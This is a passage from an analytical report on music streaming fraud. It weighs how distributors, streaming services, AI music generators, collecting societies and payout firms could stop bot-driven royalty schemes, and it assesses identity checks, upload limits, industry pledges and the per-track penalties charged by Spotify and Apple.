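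Neither set of tracks is a random sample. Musicians send their songs to SIQA in the hope of getting into a chart, which a fraudster using bots has no reason to do, and they tell it which tools they used. The chart's rules also bar cloned voices of real public figures, according to The AI Musicpreneur, which excludes many impersonators. The 828 artists in the first report submitted fewer than two tracks each, while prosecutors say Smith had hundreds of thousands.

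Musicians' own accounts of their tools are not reliable either. *SubmitHub AI Music Detector Exposes Huge Disclosure Gap* (Houghton, 2026) reports that SubmitHub, a service for pitching songs to playlists and blogs, ran a million tracks through its detector and found AI in 38% of them, yet 31% of creators denied using it. Some of those creators were probably telling the truth, since detectors are often wrong about human music.

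SIQA's figures show the distributors chosen by musicians who are open and fairly enthusiastic about using AI. Fraudsters may well like the same cheap, unlimited plans, but nobody has published which distributors delivered the tracks with fake plays. Deezer could publish this, since it knows which company sent it each track.

Even if 75% of fraudulent tracks do come through DistroKid, it would still resemble NauNet, the company with almost 40% of the spam addresses, more than it resembles the three banks. Most fraudsters it refused could open an account with a competitor the same day. DistroKid's size makes it the best place to start, but a ban will stop fraudsters only if other distributors know about it and honour it.

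### Distributors and streaming services

Distributors know the most about uploaders, including who gets the money and how many artist names one customer uses. DistroKid argues that it has no reason to welcome bad actors because it charges a flat fee and earns nothing from extra uploads. That is fair, but $24.99 a year also leaves little to spend on keeping them out, since half an hour of an employee's time would use up a good part of it.

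Human review is still affordable if people check only a small share of uploads. Nearly 12 million tracks in six months is about 65,000 a day. If software picked out 1% of them for ten minutes of human review each, the work would take about 14 people. Mistakes are the larger problem, because a distributor that closes an account takes the musician's songs off every service at once. In October, Houghton (2026) reported in *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit* that DistroKid had removed a wave of tracks after Universal sued it, and that artists who say they are innocent lost music.

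A shared list of banned uploaders would make it harder for them to switch distributors, but it would make each mistaken ban much more harmful. Tusikov's worry about private policing applies with some force here. DistroKid says that CD Baby is one of Universal's distribution arms, so Universal, the largest record company, would help decide whom its competitors may serve.

Streaming services have the other half of the evidence, the data on listeners. They are also hard to replace, because a fraudster refused by Spotify would find less money on a smaller service. However, they have a weak incentive to block fraud.

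Checking tracks when they start to earn, instead of when they arrive, would cut the work for both. Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* reports that 88% of the 253 million tracks on streaming services had fewer than 1,000 plays in 2025, so about 30 million could have passed Spotify's minimum for recording royalties. A bot operator who wants those royalties must pass the same minimum, so the fakes would be among the tracks checked. This would not have helped Emily Portman, whose fans heard the fake albums long before royalties became an issue.

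Self-publishing doesn't need this cooperation, because Amazon takes in the book, sells it and pays the author, so it has the evidence from both the upload and the sales. A ban from Amazon also shuts the author out of the biggest shop, rather than closing just one route into it.

### AI generators

Suno looks well placed to block the fraud if it really makes nine out of ten AI songs, but it has a financial incentive not to, because any fraudster who subscribes adds to its revenue. Asplund (2025), in *$147M/year GarageBand for AI music production*, estimated Suno's recurring revenue at $147 million a year and noted that its paid plans, at $8 and $24 a month, include the right to use the songs commercially.

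Suno can see the prompts and how many songs an account makes. It does not track songs once users export them, so it doesn't learn which ones appear on Spotify, or under whose name. Users of such generators create millions of recordings a day, according to *Data‑Driven Analysis of Text‑Conditioning in AI‑Generated Music* (2026), while Deezer receives about 90,000 AI tracks a day. Even if "millions" means only two million, fewer than one song in twenty reaches the streaming services. So nearly everyone Suno might question about a suspicious order would be making songs for fun.

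Limiting downloads is simpler than judging customers. RouteNote's *Suno sets out new responsible AI principles amid AI music controversy* describes download limits among the changes that Suno announced in 2026, along with watermarks, which are inaudible marks that identify a song as AI-made. A limit would target the volume that Smith wanted from AI, but it would have to be strict. If Suno allowed 500 downloads a month on its $8 plan, a fraudster who wanted 100,000 songs would need 200 monthly subscriptions. These would cost $1,600 in total, far less than the $1.2 million a year that Smith expected to make.

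Udio went much further when it settled a copyright suit with Universal in October 2025, agreeing to keep songs inside its app. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025) quotes a subscriber who called the loss of the download button "absolutely unbelievable". Udio's share was below 1% in SIQA's figures for the following spring, which Wieduwilt attributes to the download ban. He is probably right, though SIQA has no figures from before the ban for comparison.

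A determined user can get around even this ban. Maiberg made the fake Lathe of Heaven single with Udio and released it in September 2026, almost a year after the ban. He may have made it earlier, but users can also record any audio their computer plays. Banning downloads from one generator also doesn't reduce the supply of songs if users move to another. Generators such as YuE and ACE-Step run on the user's own computer, so no company can block their use. Their songs may be worse than Suno's, but quality doesn't matter when bots do the streaming.

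Generators could be more useful as sources of evidence. If Suno kept a fingerprint of every song it made, a distributor could check whether an upload came from Suno and whether the same account had made ten thousand others. For unaltered songs, this check would replace a detector's estimate and spare human musicians most false flags. It would work only for generators that took part, and Suno's customers might object to the record-keeping.

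### Collecting societies

Unlike most of the other intermediaries, the MLC can refuse a songwriter without a rival taking them on, because it is the only body that collects mechanical royalties from streaming under American law. It sees who claims to have written each song, and Smith could not hide behind those claims as easily as behind his invented artists. Its members also lose money when it pays the wrong person.

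The MLC can also object that a song has no human author, which a distributor can't do. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that AI output without meaningful human authorship does not qualify for copyright, as Wieduwilt notes. A song generated from a prompt therefore has no songwriter to pay, even though most streaming services will carry the recording. That is presumably why Smith's representatives worked so hard to persuade the MLC that he wrote his songs himself.

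The MLC pays only part of American songwriting royalties, so a fraudster it cuts off keeps more than four-fifths of the income. The MLC matters most when someone claims another writer's song, because that doesn't require a distributor.

Performance royalties are easier to move between societies, since the United States has several that collect them. Another society, AIMPRO, presented itself in March 2026 as the first for makers of generative AI works, according to *AI Music Just Hit 44% of All Uploads in 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post. AIMPRO could accept people whom other societies reject, but membership is worth little unless streaming services agree to pay the society.

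Societies also work from poor records. The British government interviewed the industry for a report on streaming metadata (*Executive Summary* (2026)) and found that some writers and performers lack identifying numbers, and that co-writers often haven't agreed their shares when they finish a song. Honest registrations can therefore arrive late or incomplete, which makes dishonest ones harder to spot.

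### Payout firms and card issuers

Banks were the weak point of the spam trade, but the firms that move royalties into an uploader's account are less well placed to stop this fraud. They already have to confirm their customers' identities under anti-money-laundering laws, but they don't know what the money is for. A $27,000 transfer from a distributor looks the same whether the listeners were fans or bots, and no test purchase can show the difference. Fraudsters can also choose from thousands of banks, whereas few banks would take spammers. A mistake would be harsh, too, because a musician who loses a bank account loses more than music income.

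Payout firms do have access to verified identities, which other intermediaries lack. Smith could invent a thousand artists, but inventing a person who passes a bank's identity check is much harder. If the distributor requires the name on its account to match the name on the bank account, a banned customer has to find somebody else willing to collect the money. The payout firm supplies the verified name, and the distributor decides whether to accept the customer.

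Card issuers see the fraudster's payments. The firm that issued debit cards to Smith's invented employees could have noticed that they all bought music subscriptions and little else. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American issuers refuse payments to the banks behind spam shops. That wouldn't work against streaming fraud, because the fraudster is the customer rather than the shop, and issuers can hardly refuse payments to Spotify. A fraudster can also switch to gift cards, or to free accounts that need no card, although plays on free accounts earn less.

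Streaming services could check the cards themselves. McCoy and colleagues describe how pill sellers screened customers by telephoning them, comparing the location of the buyer's computer with the billing address, and refusing cards from particular issuers. A service selling family plans has the same information.

### Suppliers of computers and accounts

Smith planned his operation around 52 accounts with cloud computing services. Any of those services could have closed an account, but that would not have delayed him long, because he could have switched to hijacked computers. Levchenko and colleagues put the price of a thousand hijacked computers at about $200 in Western countries and $5 to $10 in Asia. At the Western price, a separate machine for each of Smith's 1,040 bots would have cost about $208. Cloud companies would also have trouble detecting the fraud, because a bot playing music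 looks much like any other program that uses the web, and closer inspection would mean looking into customers' private business.

Making accounts more expensive can help against some kinds of abuse. Google (2015) raised the black-market price of bulk-registered Google accounts by 30% to 40% by targeting what sellers needed to create them. But streaming bots earn too much for such an increase to matter. Even at 0.3 cents a play, one of Smith's bots could earn about $57 a month, so raising the price of its place on a family plan by 40%, from $2.50 to $3.50, would hardly have deterred him.

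Companies that sell fake plays fail Kraakman's test altogether. Their business is fraud, so no rule will make them act as gatekeepers, and police action is a better response.

### The candidates compared

The ratings below are judgements and assume that each intermediary acts alone unless the last column mentions cooperation. Distributors would gain the most from cooperation, because their main weakness is that fraudsters can switch to another distributor.

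| Intermediary | Few rivals? | What it can see | Cost of a mistaken refusal | Can a fraudster switch? | Does it lose from fraud? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributors | One has about 40% of new releases, but there are many | The customer, the whole catalogue and the payout, but not who is listening | High: the music disappears everywhere | Easily, from $24.99 a year | Not directly | Strong if they share bans, otherwise moderate |
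| Streaming services | A few large ones | Plays, listeners and artist pages, but not who gets paid | Moderate: the music disappears from one service | Not without losing much of the income | Not directly | Strong, above all against bots |
| AI generators | Suno dominates the known samples | Prompts and volume, but not releases | Low: the user loses a tool | Easily, including to generators with no operator | No, since fraudsters pay for subscriptions | Weak as a barrier, useful as a source of evidence |
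| Collecting societies | Only the MLC for American mechanical royalties | Writers' names across many artists | Moderate: songwriting income stops | Hardly, for mechanical royalties | Their members do | Strong on false songwriting claims, but controls little of the money |
| Payout firms | No | Legal identity, but not what earned the money | Very high: the musician may lose a bank account | Easily, but only with another real identity | No | Weak alone, useful for confirming identity |
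| Card issuers | No | Cardholders' names and spending | Moderate | Easily | Rarely | Weak |
| Cloud and account suppliers | No | Very little | High for ordinary customers | Very easily | No | Weak |

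## What do distributors check, and does it work?

A distributor's ban will stop someone like Michael Smith only if the next distributor knows who is signing up. The usual tool is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which confirms a customer's legal identity before a company serves or pays them. The law requires banks to run these checks, but distributors mostly do so by choice or because a streaming service insists, and they differ a good deal in whom they check and when.

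### What each check can catch

Distributors can check more than identity. The table lists the main checks, roughly in the order a new customer would meet them.

| Check | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document and selfie | A banned customer signing up again | A first-time fraudster with real documents |
| Company records and sanctions lists | Invented companies | A registered company that makes false claims |
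| Login location | Some customers who lie about where they are | Anyone who tells the truth about it |
| Payout account in the customer's name | One person running many accounts | People paid to lend their names |
| Proof of a right to the artist's name | Fakes on real artists' pages | Invented artists and near-copies of a name |
| Screening of the audio | Copies of known recordings, some AI music | New songs and disguised audio |
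| Upload limit | A huge catalogue from one account | A single fake, or many accounts |
| Review of early plays | Bots, before the money goes out | Fakes with real listeners |

For an identity check, the customer photographs a passport, driving licence or identity card and then takes a selfie or short video. Software compares the face with the photo on the document and tests for liveness, meaning that the camera is filming a living person and not a printed picture. Smith would presumably have passed, and so would Maiberg, the reporter who put an AI song on Lathe of Heaven's Spotify page, since a driving licence proves a person's legal name but not which band they play in.

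When a customer is a company, FUGA, a distributor that serves labels and other distributors, advises its clients to collect registration numbers, incorporation records, tax documents and proof of who owns the business. It also recommends screening customers against sanctions lists of people and firms that governments forbid others to deal with, though few royalty fraudsters are likely to be on them. Checking company records would expose a label that doesn't exist, but the two MediaMuv men could have registered their company properly and still claimed 50,000 songs that belonged to other people.

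FUGA also suggests comparing a customer's login location with the address on the account, and treats constant use of a virtual private network as a warning sign. Login location can only be a hint, because touring bands log in from many places. Checking the payout account is more useful, because thirty customers paid into one bank account are easy to spot.

None of this would have protected Lathe of Heaven. To do that, a distributor has to check the uploader's connection to the artist. When moderators at the distributor RouteNote question a release, one way to clear it is for the artist to email them from an address listed on the artist's official profiles. Maiberg could not have done this without breaking into the band's email. This check would also stop fakes of the late saxophonist Sonny Criss, since nobody could write on his behalf without access to his estate's or label's accounts.

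Other versions of this check are weaker because the uploader picks the evidence. eMastered, an online mastering service, asks for a photo of an identity document and, if the stage name differs from the legal name, a link to a page connecting the two. The distributor Unchained Music holds a customer's first release until they fill in a form about their online presence. The company expects at least one streaming or social media profile, and asks new artists without one to create it and post something, which an impostor could do in a few minutes.

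The next step is to screen the audio. At Identity Music, a British distributor, staff listen for poor sound and long silences, and software looks for samples, beats and lyrics that match copyrighted work, according to the company's *Anti-Fraud Policy* (2025). These checks should catch sped-up copies of hit songs more often than AI songs, because people can easily fool AI-music detectors.

Identity Music also examines an applicant's past streaming data before offering a contract, and monitors streams after release. If a distributor had asked Smith for his old royalty statements in 2023, it might have seen that one man was earning money from hundreds of thousands of obscure tracks. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance's *Recommendations on Fraud Mitigation for the Digital Music Industry* (2026) proposes hold periods and minimum payout amounts, which give companies time for such a review before a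 fraudster can withdraw the money.

### Who gets checked, and when

Some distributors check the identity of everyone who joins. Too Lost began tightening its rules in July 2022 and now requires all new and existing users to prove their identity, according to its *New KYC compliance integrations and required information on the platform* (2022). Symphonic acknowledges in *Fighting Streaming Fraud at the Distributor Level* that it copied the idea. A potential client who fails gets further attempts, and Symphonic closes the account if it still can't confirm that the person is real. Under Roc Nation Distribution's *Identity Verification*, new clients can't release anything until they pass a similar check.

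LANDR, a music software company that also distributes songs, may ask customers to verify their identity at any time, but its page *Why do I need to verify my identity?* says most requests follow an event on the account that staff need to review. LANDR blocks new releases and withdrawals until the customer passes. LANDR's *Verifying My Identity* lists suspected artificial streaming as one reason to ask. Most musicians therefore avoid the check, but it works only after LANDR has noticed something. A fake like *Orca*, the album released under Emily Portman's name, might never have triggered a review because it had so few plays.

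Others check identity when customers withdraw their money. Unchained Music asks for an identity document and proof of address at withdrawal (*Do you require KYC or identification to withdraw my royalties?*). LabelGrid, another distributor, also requires verification before it pays (*Account Verification*). SoundExchange (2026), which collects American royalties for digital radio, asks creators to verify themselves when they register or manage their payments online.

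An identity check at payout comes too late to protect an impersonated artist, whose fans have already heard the fake. It may still deter impostors, since few people would show a passport to collect the $3 that a thousand plays earn. It could hurt a bot operator more than a check at sign-up, because by payout the operator has already paid for the songs and the fake listeners. But an honest musician without the right documents also learns only after releasing music that they can't collect the royalties.

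Identity Music accepts only clients its staff have vetted, which would be hard for a mass-market distributor to imitate. DistroKid has about four million users, according to Boles. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 330 people a full year, so any check on that scale has to be mostly automatic.

The checks that DistroKid describes publicly are modest. DistroKid's *Account Settings* describes a text message that confirms a new phone number, which shows that the customer has a phone. The Hearing Things reporter, already a customer, only had to tick two boxes to get within one click of releasing a recording as Wild Pink. DistroKid now also asks uploaders whether they used AI, according to Music In Africa's *DistroKid introduces AI disclosure process for new music uploads*, but it relies on their answers and asks only about new releases. It may run identity checks that it does not advertise.

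TuneCore's published identity rule covers a different service, which registers songs and collects songwriting royalties. TuneCore verifies only the account holder, even if that person manages several songwriters, so someone who falsely claims to be a songwriter's manager could pass with a genuine passport. TuneCore says it needs the check to get its customers paid, because collecting societies can withhold royalties until they know they are paying the right people.

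TikTok has put similar pressure on distributors. Until October 2024, many independents reached TikTok through a blanket licence negotiated by Merlin, an agency for independent music companies. Since that licence expired, TikTok has signed deals with distributors directly. According to Interspace Music's *TikTok Made Your Distributor the Fraud Cop*, which draws on trade press reports, these deals require artists to verify their identity before uploading music. Interspace sells identity checks to distributors, so it has an interest in making them sound unavoidable. It is unclear whether TikTok applies the same rule to its own distributor, SoundOn.

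### Does fraud fall?

The only published measure of success is in an article by Symphonic, which claims that streaming fraud fell by "upwards of 50%+ (per monthly sign ups)" after identity checks began. The wording suggests that Symphonic compared fraud with the number of new customers, but the article gives no starting figure, dates or definition of fraud. A drop of that size is plausible because Symphonic also found that most fraudulent accounts came from the same few groups, and it could now find accounts with matching identity details and ban them together.

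Even if the figure is right, it shows only that fraudsters left Symphonic. They may have opened accounts elsewhere, in which case the streaming services would have seen no improvement. Symphonic also says its users accepted the checks almost universally, but that leaves out people who gave up while signing up.

Too Lost took down over 15,000 releases and banned over 2,500 accounts, but it announced those removals together with its new identity checks, so the checks can't have caused them. It found the accounts with help from stores and streaming services, which makes the removals better evidence for sharing information than for checking passports.

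Only the streaming services could run a fair test of these checks. The test would compare the share of fake plays on each distributor's music before and after the distributor introduced a check, alongside the same figures for distributors that changed nothing.

The harm to honest musicians is a little easier to see, though the evidence consists of individual complaints. In the weeks after Universal sued DistroKid, musicians reported losing acoustic originals, covers they were paying to license through DistroKid, and recordings in the public domain. Houghton describes McGwire, an independent musician who lost six songs, one of them for supposedly using an uncleared sample of a song that came out two years after his own. Many of the notices named only Universal as the complainant and offered no way to dispute the removal. DistroKid says it removed "a very small number of recordings" in response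 to Universal's claims and regrets the disruption.

Houghton advises musicians to look for a distributor that verifies releases up front instead of removing them later. This would not have helped McGwire, because the other song didn't exist when he uploaded his, so no database could have produced a match. Somebody later wrongly assumed that the newer song was the original. An identity check would not have helped either, since nobody doubted who he was.

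Accusations of fake plays can be just as hard to answer. The Fader's *How music distributors, bots, and streaming platforms are stopping legitimate artists* (2024) describes how Devi McCallion, an established experimental musician, struggled to get her royalties after dubious claims of illicit streams and resorted to posting a YouTube video titled "Help!"

Appeal rights vary by distributor. Too Lost allows one appeal per ban. Identity Music reserves the right to act, at its sole discretion, on fraud that it only "predicts". The Music Fights Fraud Alliance recommends giving clients a fair chance to contest a decision, which seems the minimum when the evidence might be a software match.

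### Upload limits

A distributor can limit uploads without assessing the customer. In September 2023, after a wave of apparently AI-written titles, Amazon limited authors to three new self-published books a day, according to press reports at the time. It may have changed the number since. Three a day is more than 1,000 books a year, so the rule is very unlikely to have affected anyone who writes their own.

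A limit of three songs a day per account would also be enough for nearly every band. It would have inconvenienced Smith, whose AI supplier agreed to deliver 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month. He would have needed 12 to 112 accounts to upload them at 90 songs a month each. But 112 accounts at $24.99 a year cost about $2,800, a small fraction of the $1.2 million a year he expected to make.

The limit becomes much stronger if each account also needs a different real person. Suppose a cautious fraudster gives each song 13 plays a day, roughly what Smith's songs seem to have had in April 2023, and earns 0.3 cents a play:

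3 songs × 365 days = 1,095 songs after a year

1,095 songs × 13 plays × $0.003 = about $43 a day, or $15,600 a year

To reach Smith's forecast, the fraudster would need nearly 80 people with identity documents, each of whom could keep the money or talk to the police. These figures are rough, since the catalogue would double in the second year and a bolder fraudster could risk more plays per song. Still, neither the limit nor the identity check alone does much to stop a determined bot operator, but together they force someone who worked alone to recruit and pay other people.

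Some honest customers upload in bulk, such as a label releasing its back catalogue. A distributor could raise the limit for them after checking them more closely. LabelGrid already offers verified accounts higher limits, although it isn't clear whether these apply to uploads.

Upload limits don't protect an author or musician from a single fake released under their name, and neither do Amazon's identity rules. Under Amazon KDP's *Verify your identity*, the self-publishing service may ask for a passport or driving licence, and the name and country on the account must match the document. But authors may use pen names, so the name on the cover can differ from the name on the account. Whoever published the fake Jane Friedman books could have passed this check under their own name.

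### The industry's promises

IFPI launched the Streaming Integrity Initiative on September 14, 2026, the day before Universal sued DistroKid. Distributors that join make five commitments, which leave a lot unspecified.

| Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Verify customers' identities and rights | What counts as proof of a right to a song or an artist's name |
| Screen content before release for infringement, false metadata and AI-related risks | Which tools to use, and how many errors are acceptable |
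| Investigate suspicious plays and act against repeat offenders | How many offences make someone a repeat offender |
| Share information, where the law allows, so that banned customers can't switch | What to share, and who corrects a mistaken entry |
| Keep auditing and improving anti-fraud systems | Who sees the results |

In Houghton's list, "auditing" means that each distributor reviews its own technology. Schlinger (2026), in *Musikindustrie will Streaming Fraud auf Vertriebsebene eindämmen*, describes the measures as voluntary commitments. The published terms name no outside auditor and no penalty for a distributor that breaks them.

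Houghton lists 24 supporters. Nine are major record companies or distributors in their groups, counting CD Baby, which DistroKid calls an arm of Universal. The others include Symphonic, Too Lost, Ditto and RouteNote. Symphonic and Too Lost were checking their customers long before the launch, so signing required little of them.

The companies missing from the initiative are DistroKid, Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore, SoundOn, UnitedMasters, ONErpm, Stem, LANDR and Amuse. They may still run checks of their own, as LANDR does. But without DistroKid, the initiative leaves out the biggest channel for new music. DistroKid's reasons for staying out are not public, though the initiative is backed by the company that is suing it.

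At least four of the absentees have belonged to the older Music Fights Fraud Alliance. DistroKid, TuneCore and its parent Believe, and UnitedMasters were among its founders in 2023, along with Spotify and Amazon Music (Music Business Worldwide's *Believe, EMPIRE, Spotify, Amazon Music and more team up*). ONErpm, Too Lost and YouTube Music joined later (Music Business Worldwide's *Michael Lewan named Executive Director of Music Fights Fraud Alliance*). The alliance is the more promising of the two for stopping banned customers from switching distributors, because it includes the largest distributor and several of the services that hold the listening data.

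The alliance also keeps a shared database of fraud markers, which members can consult in real time, with the National Cyber-Forensics and Training Alliance, an American nonprofit where companies and police share information on cybercrime (Identity Music). Neither group has explained publicly what a marker is. It might be a bank account, an email address or a pattern of plays, and the choice matters because a fraudster can replace an email address in a minute. Smith's case can't show whether the database works, because the Florida distributor accepted his promise in March 2023, three months before the alliance was formed.

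Membership in the alliance guarantees little about a company's own checks. Vydia was another founder, and in 2026 a stranger used it to claim Murphy Campbell's videos. In June 2026 the alliance published nine recommendations, under which companies should verify identities, as banks do, before taking on a client or paying royalties. The recommendations are also voluntary. According to a draft of their web page, a company can endorse them by filling in a form that takes about three minutes. Their section on sanctions covers fraudulent clients but not members that fail to check their clients.

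It is also unclear who would discipline a member of the alliance. Its chair works for the distributor EMPIRE, its treasurer for FUGA and its secretary for Symphonic, according to SoundExchange's *Music Fights Fraud Alliance Elects New Leaders and Welcomes 12 New Members* (2026). These officers know the business, but they would be judging their own competitors and customers.

Streaming services can punish a careless distributor, since a distributor that can't deliver to Spotify has little to sell. Spotify has threatened to drop distributors over repeated impersonation, and LANDR tells customers that services hold distributors responsible for the identities behind each release. A licence condition like TikTok's binds a distributor even if it has signed no pledge. So far there is no public example of a major service cutting off a large distributor, and doing so would also remove a lot of legitimate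 music.

### Objections to identity checks

Fraudsters can borrow or forge identities. Smith got debit cards for invented employees, so he would surely have considered paying strangers for a selfie and a passport photo. Software that generates convincing faces and documents will also make forgery easier. Identity checks therefore make accounts more expensive to open but don't make fraud impossible, and the added expense matters most when a fraudster needs dozens of accounts.

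Reusing one person's documents is harder because iDenfy, TuneCore's checking service, may flag a second account for review if it is verified with the same document. But iDenfy keeps the data for up to six months, so a banned customer might be able to return after that unless TuneCore keeps its own record. iDenfy also works for Symphonic, LANDR and Roc Nation Distribution, so in principle it could recognise someone banned by one of them. However, privacy law may not allow it to compare customers across companies, and there is no sign that it does.

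Symphonic reports that many distributors fear they will lose customers if they add steps to sign-up. That is reasonable for a company acting alone, because fraudsters and honest musicians in a hurry will both prefer a competitor that asks fewer questions. There is much less reason to worry if every distributor has to ask them, so conditions set by the big streaming services would probably achieve more than a pledge signed by the distributors that are already careful.

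Privacy matters most to musicians who work under a pseudonym. An identity check doesn't require them to tell the public who they are, and some distributors learn very little themselves. LANDR and Symphonic receive the result from iDenfy and do not store the document. That protects customers if someone hacks the distributor, but it leaves a large collection of passports and faces with one supplier. eMastered asks for a link between the legal name and the stage name, which would defeat the purpose of a pseudonym if the page showing it had to be public. RouteNote's email method avoids this problem because it tests whether someone controls the artist's accounts, not what their passport says.

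A distributor's records can still be disclosed more widely than a musician expects. Universal and Sony are already asking a court for DistroKid's records of AI music, and future lawsuits might seek customers' names.

Identity checks also exclude people. Roc Nation Distribution requires customers to be at least 18 to verify an identity document, so a 16-year-old would need an adult to open the account. Amazon KDP lets a parent or guardian submit their own ID instead. According to Amazon KDP's *Accepted IDs for Identity Verification*, requirements vary by country. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document. Unchained Music does not accept residents of some countries, including Ukraine, Venezuela and Sudan, probably because of sanctions and payment problems more than royalty fraud.

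Distributors could limit the damage by requiring identity documents only once a customer's royalties pass a set amount, say $100 a year. A teenager with three songs would never have to provide them, but Smith would have had to on his first day. To stay below the threshold, he would have had to split his forecast income among about 12,000 accounts, each with its own subscription and, if the distributor matched payout accounts, its own bank account. The same threshold would not work for checking artists' names. Emily Portman's impostor earned at most about $60 on Spotify, so a distributor that wants to protect artists like her has to ask for proof of the name before releasing the first song.

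## Do fines, withheld royalties and different payout rules change behaviour?

Streaming services can take money back through their contracts with distributors, though they have no contract with most uploaders. Spotify and Apple Music now charge for fake plays as well as refusing to pay for them. A service can also change how it divides royalties, so that fake plays earn less even when nobody spots them.

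### What each service takes

Spotify pays nothing for plays it identifies as artificial and leaves them out of charts and public play counts. According to its policy *Artificial streaming and paid 3rd-party services that guarantee streams*, Spotify also charges the label or distributor for each track with "flagrant" artificial streaming, meaning a very high rate of it. The policy doesn't specify the rate or the charge. The distributor FUGA puts the charge at €10 per track per month. *Spotify Plans to Charge for*, from the distributor Hapilos, cites several distribution executives and puts the threshold at more than 90% of a track's plays.

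Apple Music charges distributors a percentage of what fake plays would have earned. Its reports to them list the fake plays excluded for each track, the royalty per play and an "adjustment rate", and multiplying the three presumably gives the deduction. Apple does not list the criteria that determine the rate. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple Music doubles the penalty for fraudulent streaming*, Apple recently raised the range from 5–25% to 10–50%. A million excluded plays at half a cent each would cost a distributor between $500 and $2,500, in addition to the $5,000 that Apple doesn't pay.

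Deezer excludes fake plays from its royalty calculation and, as PCWPlus reports, now also deletes the AI tracks involved. It does not appear to fine anyone.

| Service | Trigger | Penalty beyond the lost royalties | Who pays first | Does the uploader pay in the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Reportedly, over 90% of a track's plays are fake | About €10 per track per month | Label or distributor | Usually, through a deduction |
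| Apple Music | Fake plays that meet unpublished criteria | 10–50% of what they would have earned | Label or distributor | At CD Baby, yes |
| Deezer | Fake plays on fully AI-generated tracks | Deletion of the track | Nobody | The uploader loses the track |

Withholding alone is a weak deterrent, because a fraudster who gets caught is no worse off than one who never tried, apart from the cost of the bots. A percentage penalty changes this. If a service catches a share d of the fake plays and charges a penalty rate r on them, each dollar's worth of fake plays brings in

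(1 − d) − d × r

The fraudster's takings after fines fall to zero when d = 1 ÷ (1 + r), where d is the share of fake plays caught and r is the fine rate. Apple had to catch 80% of fake plays to reach that point at its old top rate of 25%, but only two-thirds at the new top rate of 50%. At the bottom of the range, the required share fell only from 95% to 91%.

Spotify's flat charge works differently because it is the same for a track with 200 fake plays as for one with 20,000. The table assumes that the charge is $11, that each play earns 0.3 cents, and that in any month Spotify catches either all of a track's fake plays or none.

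| Fake plays per track per month | Earnings if Spotify misses them | Chance of being caught above which the track loses money |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | $0.60 | 5% |
| 2,000 | $6 | 35% |
| 20,000 | $60 | 85% |

The charge costs the most for schemes that, like Michael Smith's, spread plays thinly across many tracks. If it had existed in 2019 and Spotify had flagged 10,000 of his AI songs, one month's charges would have been about $110,000, as much as he was then earning per month from all services. But nobody outside Spotify knows whether it catches as many as 5% of such tracks.

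The reported 90% trigger also favours artists who already have an audience, because someone with a million real plays could add almost nine million fake ones without crossing it. Hypebot's *Spotify to charge $10 per song for fake streams* quotes a critic who said it was as if Spotify implied that boosting streams by 50% or 60% was fine. That is a little harsh, since an artist below the trigger avoids the fine but still isn't paid for any fake plays Spotify finds.

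### Have fake plays fallen?

Apple has made the strongest claims. It started its programme in October 2022 with a report showing distributors which of their streams were under review (Apple, 2022). In March 2023 it told industry partners that manipulated streams had made up 0.3% of all streams since the launch, and that half of the distributors it had flagged had cut manipulation by more than 45%. Its internal figures also suggested that manipulation had fallen by 30% overall.

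These figures are encouraging but can't show that the penalties caused the drop. Apple launched its financial penalties alongside new tools and daily reports, and an honest distributor might have acted on the reports alone. Distributors that Apple flagged after an unusually bad period would probably have improved somewhat anyway. The total would also fall if fraudsters learned to hide better or moved their bots to another service.

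The later figures don't show a further decline. If manipulation fell by 30% to 0.3%, it started at about 0.43%. In early 2026 Apple's head of music, Oliver Schusser, said the company had found and refused to pay for as many as 2 billion fraudulent streams in 2025, which RouteNote reports was less than 0.5% of listening. That could mean 0.2%, or 0.45% and no improvement since before the penalties. Apple's methods have also changed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Apple (2023) added more stream checks that November, and Apple's *Measuring Impact* describes newer models that identify AI-generated songs.

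The 2 billion streams would have earned about $17 million, based on a law firm's royalty calculator cited in *Apple Music says it demonetised two billion "fraudulent" music streams last year* (Ross, 2026). If Apple applied its new rates to all of them, the penalties would total between $1.7 million and $8.5 million a year, shared among all the distributors and labels responsible. That is a small sum for the industry but could matter a lot to a small distributor with a few fraudulent customers.

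Deezer's experience suggests that withholding royalties on its own does little. Deezer estimated that fake plays made up 7% of its streams in 2023 and, more recently, 8%. The number of AI tracks arriving each day, most of which Deezer attributes to fraud, rose ninefold between January 2025 and June 2026, even though Deezer refused to pay for the fake plays it found on them. But Deezer is a small service, and distributors send tracks to it along with Spotify and Apple Music at no extra cost, so a fraudster has no reason to leave it out even if it never pays.

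Spotify has not published comparable figures. It says only that it believes the charge "meaningfully deters" distributors from carrying the music of known bad actors.

Apple could run a much better test with data it already has. To keep the method consistent, it could apply its current detector to listening records from before October 2022, then compare distributors that paid different penalty rates. The U.S. Copyright Office, which opened an inquiry into streaming fraud in October 2026 (Houghton, 2026, *US Copyright Office Probes Music Streaming Fraud*), would be well placed to ask for the results.

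### What a fraudster is worth to a distributor

Spotify charges the distributor, which passes the charge on to the customer. CD Baby shows the fee in the artist's account as a negative transaction of about $10 to $11 per track per month, and it shows Apple's deduction the same way. The distributor loses nothing if the customer has money in the account, but it will struggle to recover the fee if the customer has already withdrawn everything.

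When Spotify announced the charge, DistroKid's head, Kaplan, objected that it would punish distributors for something they can't anticipate and that streaming services are best placed to see (CMU (2023)). His objection is fair for a track's first month, since the distributor doesn't see who is listening. But Spotify sends distributors monthly reports of what it has found. If a distributor reads one and takes no action against the customer, it could have prevented the next month's charge.

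The opening example of a fraudster who makes $9,900 a month is a useful test of DistroKid's argument about its flat fee and Universal's "pipeline" accusation.

| | Flat fee of $24.99 a year | 9% commission |
|---|---|---|
| Income from the fraudster's plays in a year if nobody notices | $0 | about $10,700 |
| Subscription income | $24.99 | $0 |
| Cost if Spotify charges for 100 tracks and the account is empty | $1,100 | $1,100 |

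(The commission column leaves out CD Baby's release fees.)

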